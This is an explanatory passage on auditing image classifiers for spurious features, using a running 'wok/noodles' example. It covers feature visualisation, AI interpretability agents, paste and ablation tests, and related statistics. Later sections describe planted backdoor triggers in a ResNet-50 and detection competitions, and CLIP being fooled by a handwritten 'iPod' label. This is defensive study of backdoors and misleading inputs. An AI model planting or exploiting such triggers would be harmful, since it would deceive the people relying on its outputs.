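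People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have read a visualisation correctly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when the references were photographs, but for at most two networks when they were visualisations. In the 2026 study, people were most confident about DINOv2's directions, although it ranked last of the six networks in the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed.

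### A blinded procedure for the wok audit

An auditor can guard against these errors by separating the people who read the images from the person who suspects noodles.

1. Mix the units under investigation with control units from the same layer that contribute little to "wok". Put them in random order and remove all labels. For a visualisation of the "wok" logit, use the logits of other kitchen objects as controls.
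2. Recruit several readers, for example five, who know neither the label nor the suspected feature. Tell them that the feature need not be the main object, as Colin and colleagues told their participants.
3. Show the visualisations first. Ask each reader, working alone, to describe what the images have in common and to list anything else the unit might respond to.
4. Add dataset examples, including some that activate the unit only moderately, and ask for a second description. Keep both.
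5. Have someone who does not know which units are controls sort the descriptions into groups, such as "noodles", "rope" and "fringe".
6. Calculate how well the readers agree, and how often each group occurs among the controls.
7. Write down the hypothesis, its main rivals and the result that would refute it before testing any effect on the label.

If readers see the visualisations first, an auditor can tell whether the images suggested noodles on their own or only after the readers had seen photographs of food. Other interpretations, such as rope, matter for the next stage because a test that adds only noodles cannot show whether rope would have had the same effect.

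The control units provide a false-alarm rate. Suppose readers write "noodles" for 10 per cent of them. If each of five readers independently had a 10 per cent chance of writing it for the unit under investigation, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 0.9 per cent, so three matching descriptions would be hard to explain by chance. But the readers' errors may not be independent, because all five see the same image. A tangle of pale strands that looks like noodles but is something else may mislead all of them.

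Simple percentages overstate agreement when most units have nothing to do with noodles. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each mark 4 of 40 units as noodle-like, and 2 of those units are the same. They agree on these 2 and on the 34 that neither marked, which is 90 per cent of the units. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. With more readers, the auditor can average kappa over all pairs. For free descriptions, Colin and colleagues instead used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then averaged the similarity between the lists.

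Each step responds to a weakness in the experiments or a known reading error, but nobody appears to have tested the procedure as a whole.

### AI models as readers

Software can describe many more units than people can. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), an early method called Network Dissection compared the regions where a unit was active with regions that people had labelled by hand, so it could describe units only with those labels. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes open-ended descriptions. An audit with MILAN found units that were sensitive to human faces, even though the datasets had been designed to obscure faces. Another method describes a polysemantic unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This format would suit a unit that responds to both noodles and wicker.

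These methods describe a unit without testing the description through new experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presents MAIA, an AI agent that runs such experiments. It finds dataset examples, generates and edits pictures, and observes how the unit responds. On artificial units with known answers, its descriptions were comparable to human experts'. Earlier agents had done less well, failing to accurately describe almost half of the functions in a benchmark with known answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*.

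MAIA's successor, SAIA, also checks its own conclusions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tested it on 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies. Each classifier combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if a particular attribute was missing. For example, one recognised birds less confidently without a beach in the background. SAIA had up to ten rounds to revise its explanation, and could stop once the classifier gave clearly different scores to pictures with and without the suspected attribute.

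The researchers tested each description by generating ten pictures that should score high if it was correct and ten that should score low, then counting how many scored as predicted. SAIA beat MAIA and the best of ten MAIA-style runs, as well as a MILAN-style method. However, SAIA uses almost the same test to choose its answer, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't. The researchers also had GPT-4 choose which of two descriptions was closer to the known answer. It chose SAIA's about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

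SAIA did much worse when either of two attributes was enough for a classifier than when both were required. The researchers built five classifiers of each kind, including one that required both a wooden bench and a beach. SAIA found both attributes in 80 per cent of the classifiers that required both but only 20 per cent of the others, probably because it stopped after finding one. MAIA never found both in either group. This resembles a person naming one feature when several are present. If an agent reports that noodles raise a classifier's "wok" score, the auditor should ask it to look for something else that raises the score in pictures without noodles.

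Expectations can mislead an agent too. SAIA was less accurate when the dependency contradicted common associations, as with a detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's prior knowledge limits its hypotheses and leads to confirmation bias. A model that has learned to associate woks with noodles might propose noodles for the same reason. SAIA also depends on an image generator, which may draw rare objects badly. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models are far more capable, so these figures probably understate what an agent can now do. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) presents a newer method that also verifies hypotheses about what a unit responds to.

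A better model doesn't help if wrong descriptions can score as well as the right one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. Among pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active for the dogs and the cat. If raters see only the three pictures that activate the unit, "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. If they check only whether the unit responds to pictures that fit the description, "dog" also gets a perfect score. One way to penalise both errors is to divide the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do either. "Pet" then scores 3/3, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 3/6.

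Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including the one just described and the ordinary correlation between activations and labels. Judging a description only by the images that activate the unit most strongly failed. Comparing the unit's average activation with and without the feature also failed, and MAIA's developers had used a close variant of that measure. An auditor scoring the description "noodles" should therefore use a broad set of new photographs, including some of other foods and some that barely activate the unit.

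SAIA and MAIA work mainly from dataset examples and pictures they generate or edit, so their results don't show how well AI models read feature visualisations. An auditor who wants a model to read them can test it like any other reader, with the same control units and no mention of woks or noodles in its instructions.

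## Testing whether the feature changes the label

If readers independently describe the visualisations for "wok" as noodles, the auditor can test whether noodles change the label by adding them to real photographs or removing them. The auditor first has to decide which photographs to use, how to alter them, what to compare the results with, and which label changes to count.

### The patch tests of 2019

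Carter and colleagues tested the noodle hypothesis in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Three of their comparisons between similar labels in InceptionV1 each suggested something that might change a photograph's label if pasted into it.

| Photograph | Pasted patch | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | Noodles | "Wok" |
| Snorkel | Something round, shiny and metallic | "Scuba diver" |
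| Grey whale | A baseball | "Great white shark" |

Pasting in noodles would change the label because noodles appear with woks in the training photographs, whereas pasting in a baseball would change it because a baseball resembles a shark's mouth. The label would change in either case, so an auditor can't use a paste test to distinguish between these explanations. An auditor who wants to know why noodles matter also has to look at the training photographs.

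The researchers first tried one patch on one photograph for each hypothesis. A small baseball changed the label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", but a larger one changed it to "baseball". The noodles lowered the score for "frying pan", but by less than the other patches had lowered the scores for the original labels. This fits the noodles' position near the middle of the atlas.

They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the label to the predicted one in about 2 of 5 photographs. With the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. OpenAI reported a rate of 45 per cent for noodles in the corner of the picture, and up to 93 per cent for some patches that exploit a detector's response to two different things.

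A patch can also change the label by hiding part of the original object, so Carter and colleagues compared each patch with one made of random noise. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the rate for the noise patch, so we can't tell how much the noodles contributed to the 45 per cent. For a fair comparison, the noise patch also needs the same choice of corners and sizes, because each extra attempt is another chance to change the label. If the corners were independent, a patch with a 10 per cent chance of changing the label in any one corner would change it in at least one of four corners 34 per cent of the time.

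The researchers noted that some pairs of labels yielded no such patch, that some of the visualised features had no effect when pasted in, and that they had tested only one network. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to fool a classifier, work far more reliably. So the success rates apply to hypotheses the researchers had selected, and a feature an auditor picks from a visualisation may well have no effect on the label.

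### Pasting the feature in

A paste test measures whether adding a feature to an image is enough to change the label. A patch that covers the handle of a frying pan could change the label just by lowering the "frying pan" logit, so an auditor should record the logits for both the original and the new label and, where possible, place the patch over the background rather than the pan.

A noise patch controls for the covered area but not for much else. Several controls of the same size, in the same place, can answer different questions:

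- A patch of noise or plain colour shows the effect of covering that part of the picture.
- A patch of rice or salad shows whether any food would do.
- A patch of rope tests a rival reading of the visualisation.

A patch of noodles cut from a photograph of a wok may include a piece of the rim, in which case the classifier could be responding to the wok. Using noodles from a plate or a bowl avoids this. The auditor should count answers of "carbonara" separately, since noodles strongly support that label and a large patch may become the main object in the image, as the baseball did.

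A rectangle of noodles floating beside a pan is also an unnatural picture. If the rectangle doesn't change the label, the classifier may still respond to noodles in the pan, and if it does change the label, the same error may be rare in ordinary photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for unaltered photographs that show only the suspected feature. They ranked the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by how strongly each activated the combination of units behind the feature. Then they looked for pictures that four classifiers assigned to the class although the class object was absent. Some of the bird-feeder pictures they found showed bees on the feeder. The classifiers labelled these pictures "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

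The researchers built a test set from such searches, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the feature without the object and at least two of the four classifiers gave it the wrong label. The set shows that these features can produce the label in ordinary photographs, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose photographs that classifiers had already mislabelled. To estimate a rate for noodles, an auditor would have to collect photographs of noodles without woks before seeing any of the classifier's answers.

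Noodles in real photographs come with chopsticks, steam and sauce, any of which might raise the classifier's score for "wok". Pasting noodles into a picture isolates their effect but makes the picture unnatural, so the evidence is much stronger if the results from real photographs and pasted images agree.

### Removing or replacing the feature

Removing the noodles from a photograph of a wok tests whether they are necessary for the label. The simplest way to remove them is to paint over them in black, but this can change the label for reasons other than the noodles' absence.

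Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out a growing number of 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The predicted label soon changed, even when they covered the least relevant squares first. The network labelled one photograph of a flatworm a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares they covered. Across many photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the new labels had little to do with its content. Masks of other colours and shapes led to similar conclusions.

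A single black blob over some noodles is a milder change than a scattering of squares, but the auditor still needs a control that covers an equal area elsewhere in the photograph. It also helps to look at the new label, since a change from "wok" to "frying pan" fits the hypothesis, whereas a change to "crossword puzzle" suggests that the mask itself caused the change. The shape of the mask matters too. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a mask that follows an object's outline still reveals its shape, while a rectangular box around the object can hide a large part of the picture.

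Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal because the auditor can leave out the patches that contain noodles without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues left out patches in their experiments, a small transformer mostly kept its original label or switched to a related one. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels. Training them on partly blacked-out pictures reduced the problem, but the retrained network is not the one that someone intends to use.

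Another option is inpainting, in which a program fills the gap with something that fits the surroundings. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used it to remove objects from photographs and measure how much a classifier depended on context. The study removed only objects that covered less than 30 per cent of the picture, because the program struggled to invent most of a scene. Noodles that fill a wok in a close-up could exceed that limit, and a watery background almost certainly would. An advantage of the program is that it had no access to the classifier, so nothing steered it towards changes that would fool the classifier.

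The auditor can also replace the noodles with rice. If removing the noodles changes the label but replacing them with rice does not, the label may depend on there being food in the pan, but not noodles in particular.

A classifier may still use a feature even if removing it doesn't change the label. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Without the headlights, the model can still recognise the car from the other parts. Noodles could likewise be sufficient for "wok" without being necessary.

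### Editing the picture with an image generator

An image generator can add noodles to the pan, with matching light and shadows, or remove them. Researchers use generators in two ways that support different conclusions. One is to choose an edit beforehand and check whether the label changes. The other is to have a program search for any realistic edit that changes the label, producing what is called a counterfactual image, and then work out what the program altered. This search is a good way to find hypotheses, but its success rate doesn't estimate a feature's effect, because the program keeps trying edits until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

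*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes edits that people chose in advance. To test whether hair length affected face classifiers, the researchers painted strokes on 160 photographs, using the colour of the hair to lengthen it and the colour of the background to shorten it. A diffusion model turned the strokes into realistic hair and left the rest of the face unchanged. The researchers then measured how often the prediction changed. An auditor could use the same method to add pale strands to a photograph of a frying pan.

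Generators often change more than the user asked for. If a generator learned from photographs in which noodles are usually in woks, a request to add noodles might also make the pan rounder and deeper. The label would then change because the pan looks more like a wok.

Ding and colleagues built an automatic check for such side effects while testing models that answer questions about pictures. One program finds and outlines the object that should change. Another aligns the original and edited pictures and measures how many pixels changed inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside did. On 128 edits, the check's results matched one human judge's 90 per cent of the time and another's 95 per cent of the time. The judges agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time.

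For a wok audit, the 30 per cent limit would be too high. A new rim or a missing handle takes up much less of the picture and could easily change the label. Someone who doesn't know the classifier's answers should also compare each pair of pictures and reject those in which the pan has changed. The auditor should report the number of rejected pairs, because the remaining photographs may be unusually easy to edit.

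Programs that search for counterfactual images have found plausible faults. *DocVCE* (2025) applied this kind of search to classifiers that sort scanned documents by type. In some cases, adding or deleting an identification number changed the predicted type. Earlier work with attribution methods had suggested the same fault.

But a high success rate can be a bad sign. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed an older generator to succeed on every photograph, the pictures became much less realistic, and a face that was supposed to smile got glowing teeth. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) tries to limit unwanted changes by penalising edits to features that merely accompany the label.

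The most detailed recent work for this purpose dates from October 2026. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a sparse autoencoder to edit one direction at a time:

1. CLIP converts the photograph into a list of numbers, and the autoencoder breaks the list down into directions.
2. The program raises or lowers the strength of one direction to the most extreme value found in a set of real photographs.
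3. A diffusion model redraws the photograph from the altered numbers.
4. The classifier under test labels the new picture, and CLIP processes it again to confirm that the chosen direction moved as intended.

To save time, the program first uses a simple approximation of the classifier to predict which edits will change the label. The later steps matter because they rule out many of these predicted changes. The team trained one classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats on photographs selected so that a water jet revealed the answer. For the water-jet direction, the approximation predicted 444 label changes. The real classifier changed its answer in 109 of those cases, and 92 passed the final check. For another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 predicted changes passed the final check. An auditor relying on the predictions alone would have ranked that direction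 second.

The final check confirms only that a number inside CLIP changed. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars, and a direction named "tracks" produced 40 confirmed changes in it. The edited pictures often showed a track with no railway car. The classifier labelled such pictures "freight car", which is a real fault, but the experiment doesn't show that adding rails to a picture of a passenger car would change its label. They acknowledge that these edits often rearranged the whole scene.

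They also retrained the fireboat classifier on edited pictures so that it would stop relying on the directions they considered spurious, including the water jet. Its accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 per cent on photographs without a jet and from 98.8 to 99.3 per cent on those with one. One would expect the larger gain on photographs without a jet if the classifier had been using the jet as a shortcut. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods of correcting classifiers and found this kind of retraining the most consistently effective, although Bender had helped to develop it.

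An auditor without a generator could optimise the photograph directly, as *Feature Accentuation* does. That method is designed to raise the target's activation, so a change in the label afterwards isn't evidence that the classifier responds to noodles.

### Switching off the unit

The tests so far alter the picture. An auditor can also leave the picture unchanged, set a unit's activation to zero and run the rest of the network as usual to test whether the label depends on that unit.

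In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They studied the 512 units of its last convolutional layer and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Units switched off | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
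|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the top 20 lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) likewise found that losing one unit tends to have little effect on overall accuracy but can seriously reduce accuracy on a few classes. An auditor should therefore measure the effect on "wok" and "frying pan" instead of on overall accuracy.

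This test shows that the label depends on the unit, but not that it depends on noodles, because the unit may be polysemantic. Zero may also be an unusual value for the unit, giving the rest of the network a combination of activations that no photograph would produce, so it is useful to repeat the test with the unit set to its average value for frying pans. If several units respond to noodles, switching off one may have no visible effect.

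Combining this test with the paste test shows whether the patch changes the label through that unit. Suppose a noodle patch changes the label of 45 out of 100 frying pans to "wok", but only 15 when the unit is switched off. If a control patch changes equally few labels whether the unit is on or off, much of the noodles' effect passes through that unit. If the noodle patch still changes 45 labels with the unit off, the auditor has used the visualisation to find a real feature of the classifier but has linked it to the wrong unit.

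### A paired test worked through

The numbers in this example are also invented. An auditor has 200 photographs that the classifier correctly labels "frying pan". They make two copies of each, one with a patch of noodles in the corner and one with a patch of rice of the same size in the same place. They then count how many of the noodle copies and how many of the rice copies the classifier labels "wok".

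| | Rice patch gives "wok" | Rice patch does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle patch gives "wok" | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Noodle patch does not | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The noodle patch changes 110 labels, or 55 per cent, but reporting that figure alone would exaggerate the effect of noodles. The rice patch changes 30, or 15 per cent. Photographs that respond the same way to both patches cancel out, so the difference depends only on the 90 that change with noodles alone and the 10 that change with rice alone:

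difference = (90 − 10) / 200 = 0.40

To calculate the uncertainty, let b be 90, c be 10 and n be 200. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error from having only a sample of photographs, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(100 − 6,400/200) / 200 = √68 / 200 ≈ 0.041

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side:

0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.041 ≈ 0.32 to 0.48

The noodle patch changes the label 40 percentage points more often than the rice patch, with an interval of about 32 to 48 points.

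McNemar's test measures how surprising the result would be if the two patches were equally effective. Each of the 100 photographs whose label changes with only one patch would then be as likely to change with the rice patch as with the noodle patch. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 90 to 10 would be far below one in a trillion.

If 12 photographs had changed label only with noodles and 8 only with rice, the difference would be 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 6. The auditor could then rule out a large effect of this patch on such photographs, but not a small one.

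The interval also doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other pictures of noodles. Suppose the auditor repeats the test with five different noodle patches, and the differences are 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 points. The average is still 40, but a 95 per cent interval that treats the patches as a sample of possible noodle patches runs from about 20 to 60. Adding thousands of photographs would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five patches. The same applies to the 2019 tests, in which ten patches on 1,000 photographs produced 10,000 results but still covered only ten patches.

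### New photographs and stricter thresholds

An auditor should test a hypothesis on different photographs from the ones that suggested it. An auditor who notices noodles in a set of dataset examples has found a pattern that is strong in that set partly by chance, and the same photographs will tend to confirm it. Bau and colleagues guarded against this by ranking units on training photographs, then using held-out photographs to measure the effect of switching those units off. Carter and colleagues tested their patches on photographs from ImageNet's training set, which had also supplied the activations for the atlas. The classifier had been trained on those photographs too, so its answers might differ on new ones.

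Choosing the best of several patches creates a similar bias. If 20 patches all have a true effect of 10 points, and each is measured with a standard error of 4, the highest of the 20 results will average between 17 and 18 points. If the auditor tests that patch again on new photographs, the result will tend to fall back to 10.

Testing many features also produces false alarms. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, a feature with no effect has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to have one. If the auditor tests 20 such features independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

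1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5 per cent. The matching interval for the noodle patch would be wider, at about 28 to 52 points, but still well above zero, so the patch's effect would easily pass. A weak effect might not pass, and the auditor would then need more photographs to detect it.

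The number of tests includes those the auditor tried but left out of the report. Placing one patch in four corners at three sizes already gives 12 versions. It is more efficient to divide the photographs into two groups at the start. The auditor can try any number of features, patches and positions on the first group, then write down a single prediction and test it once on the second. That final test needs no correction for multiple tests if nobody has already looked at the classifier's answers for the second group.

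## How often audits of this kind find faults

A paste test can confirm that noodles change a label, but it can't show how many other features the auditor never thought to test. To estimate that, researchers plant faults in a network and count how many a method helps people find. They can also count the faults a method turns up in an ordinary network, but then nobody knows how many it missed.

### Twelve planted faults

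The main benchmark is the one Casper and colleagues used to compare the logit with individual units. They planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50, in three groups of four. In the first group, each trigger is a small picture pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face. In the second, it is a style that covers the whole image, such as wood grain. In the third, it is an everyday object that is really in the photograph (a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut). A fork, for example, can make the network label the photograph "cicada". Pasted pictures and styles produced the wrong label in 82 to 100 per cent of test images, and objects in 31 to 43 per cent.

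The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have. They used only the pasted pictures, whose position they knew, and measured how well each heatmap matched that position. For comparison, they ran a simple edge detector, which marks outlines and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the score, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better on average. The measure is strict, since a heatmap that marks only the eyes of the smiley face scores badly but might still help a person.

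They then tested nine methods that produce images without photographs of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, two targeting the wrong label's logit and two targeting the ten units that contributed most to it. For each target, one version used the Fourier method and the other used a CPPN, a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. Most of the other methods optimise a patch that produces the wrong label when pasted into other photographs. Some of these use an image generator to make the patch look more natural, and one replaces the generated patch with similar pieces of real photographs.

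For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the faults in each group.

| Images shown | Pasted pictures | Styles | Objects | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
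| Feature visualisation of the logit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation of ten units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation of the logit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Feature visualisation of ten units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Trigger reconstruction (TABOR) | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patch from a generator with altered activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
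| Patch from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Search for natural patches | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With the Fourier method, the standard form of feature visualisation, people did no better than guessing. Changing only how the computer represents the image raised the result for the logit from 12 to 37 per cent. The best single method reached 47 per cent, but 12 faults are too few to conclude that it is better than the CPPN. If the 12 faults are treated as a sample of possible faults, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 31 percentage points.

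Success rates varied widely between faults. With CPPN images of the logit, 97 per cent of people identified the smiley face and 83 per cent the fork, but only 4 per cent identified the doughnut and 1 per cent a strawberry. These last two rates are so far below chance (12.5 per cent) that the images must have pointed people towards a wrong answer. Patches from the retrained generator also misled people about the fork, which only 1 per cent identified, although everyone who saw its patches for the sandwich identified it correctly.

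For each of the eight pasted pictures and objects, at least one method let 69 per cent or more of people find the trigger. An auditor can't know in advance which method that will be, and showing people the images from every method doesn't fully solve the problem. When people saw only the retrained generator's images, 86 per cent chose the doughnut, but only 45 per cent did when they saw the images from all nine methods. No method worked well for styles, where the highest result was 45 per cent, for jellybeans.

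Casper and colleagues also tried using CLIP in place of the people, and it did worse. This is weak evidence of how current AI models would do, because they are far more capable.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used the same network. According to the organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the main task was to beat the 49 per cent that people had achieved with all nine methods together. Yun's team did so with an improved version of the retrained generator.

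The runner-up, a method called FEUD, generates a patch, has an AI model describe it, and uses a diffusion model to redraw it more realistically. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on planted faults, lists FEUD's result for each fault. People identified the clownfish 92 per cent of the time and the sandwich 88 per cent, but the apple only 3 per cent. The average over the 12 faults is about 45 per cent, so only the winning entry beat the earlier result.

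In a second task, entrants had to find four more planted faults using any method. They knew the wrong label each fault produced and that each trigger was an ordinary object, but they had no list of possible triggers.

| Entry | "Lawn mower" (spoon) | "Drum" (carrot) | "Coho salmon" (chair) | "Punching bag" (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
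| Nicolson | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moore and colleagues (FEUD) | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| Hieu Minh Nguyen | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct, which is encouraging because naming a trigger is harder than choosing it from a list. But the two entries that found all four triggers did so by comparing the faulty network with a normal ImageNet network, which most auditors don't have. Nicolson, for example, measured how sensitive each network was to a large set of words and looked for words that affected only the faulty one. If the noodles come from ImageNet itself, a second network trained on ImageNet will probably have the same fault, and the comparison won't reveal it.

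Tagade and Rumbelow's entry was the closest to ordinary feature visualisation. They found that maximising the logit tended to hide the planted triggers behind stronger features that the network had learned normally. They changed the objective to address this, but still saw the problem in their results. Two of the wrong guesses in the table look like the same kind of error, since boxing gloves go with a punching bag and a barrel is shaped like a drum.

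### Faults in ordinary classifiers

Barlow, an early system for ordinary networks, starts from the classifier's mistakes (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*). It uses the units of a second network, trained to resist adversarial examples, because visualisations of such units are easier to read. For each class, software picks the 20 units whose activations best indicate whether the classifier will be wrong, then looks for an activation threshold that separates groups of photographs on which the classifier makes many errors from groups on which it makes few.

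For purses, the software picked a unit that appeared to respond to buckles. A standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 31 per cent of all purses in the training set, but 42 per cent of those that activated this unit weakly. The published figures imply an error rate of about 21 per cent for the other purses. The researchers called the buckle an overemphasised feature rather than a spurious one because it is part of a purse. Similarly, when the network predicted "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong more often if the picture had no dog collar.

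To see how common such patterns are, Singla and colleagues looked for groups of photographs that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average and contained more than a fifth of the class's errors. They found such a group in 60 per cent of ImageNet classes using a single threshold on one unit, and in 90 per cent by combining up to three thresholds. These figures show how often errors cluster, but the causes are unconfirmed; for example, nobody removed the buckles to see whether the classifier then made more mistakes.

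Crowdworkers in the study also reported which pictures they found useful. For each of 1,200 units, they saw the photographs that activated it most, heatmaps, and computer-altered versions of the photographs that raised the activation. The altered photographs are a form of feature visualisation that starts from a real image. Crowdworkers found the heatmaps most useful in 43 per cent of answers, the altered photographs in 18 per cent, and both in 32 per cent. The altered photographs therefore helped in about half of the cases, though this measures people's preferences and not whether they were right.

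Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow on two groups of photographs each. Ten could describe the features behind both groups, and the other four could do so for one. One participant noticed that the network seemed to use hair to recognise seat belts. The first group was always one that crowdworkers had found easy to describe, so the results are probably better than an auditor should expect on a class chosen at random.

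Barlow can't find a spurious feature that helps the classifier answer correctly, because such a feature causes no errors in the training photographs. For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi therefore ignored the errors and selected the five units that contributed most to each class. Crowdworkers saw the same three kinds of picture as in the Barlow study and judged whether each unit responded to the object itself, to a separate object or to the background.

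In 232 classes, 160 of 1,160 units were judged spurious, or 14 per cent. The researchers had chosen these classes partly for their unusually high or low accuracy, but the rate was similar in the remaining 768 classes, for which *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports 468 spurious units out of 3,840, or 12 per cent. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 crowdworkers made these later judgements. Of all 1,000 classes, 357 had at least one spurious unit among their top five, and in 15 all five were spurious.

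A further check tested whether the first interpretation of each unit, based on five photographs, also fitted a larger set from the same class. It did for 96 per cent of the core units but only 87 per cent of the spurious ones. An auditor therefore has more reason to look at further examples after identifying a spurious feature from a few photographs than after identifying part of the object.

The units came from a network trained to resist adversarial examples, so the judgements alone do not show that other classifiers depend on the same features. Singla and Feizi checked this with the noise test they applied to woks. In four standard networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much overall as noise on core regions. The effect was extreme for some classes, such as "drake" (a male duck). Noise on the regions for any of the spurious units for that class lowered a ResNet-50's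 accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on the regions for any of the core units lowered it by less than 5.

How many faults ImageNet classifiers have depends on what counts as a fault. The figure of 357 classes includes every class with a feature outside the object among its top five. Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter test and found 100 features, each of which misled classifiers even when the object was absent. These 100 are a minimum, not an estimate of the total. In all of these studies, people saw generated images together with real photographs and heatmaps, so the studies don't show how many faults people would have missed without the generated images.

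### Words and objects in CLIP

One of the best-known faults found this way is in CLIP. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied its units with feature visualisations and dataset examples, and found many that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

If one unit responds to both an object and its written name, the written name might have the same effect on the label as the object. The researchers tested this by sticking a handwritten note that read "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also found a unit that responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When they put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP labelled it "piggy bank".

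As in the wok audit, the pictures suggested a hypothesis and a test on real photographs confirmed it. The fault also affects any object whose name can be written down, not just a single class. But CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, many of which contain writing, so somebody might have thought of this test without looking at any units.

### When people do not know what to look for

In a less encouraging 2022 study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on spurious signals that they had put into the training images, then tested whether explanation methods could reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know what the signal was. The methods were ineffective in this test, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Blurred backgrounds resemble the styles that people failed to identify in the benchmark of planted faults.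 Attribution methods also sometimes wrongly indicated that a network relied on a spurious signal.

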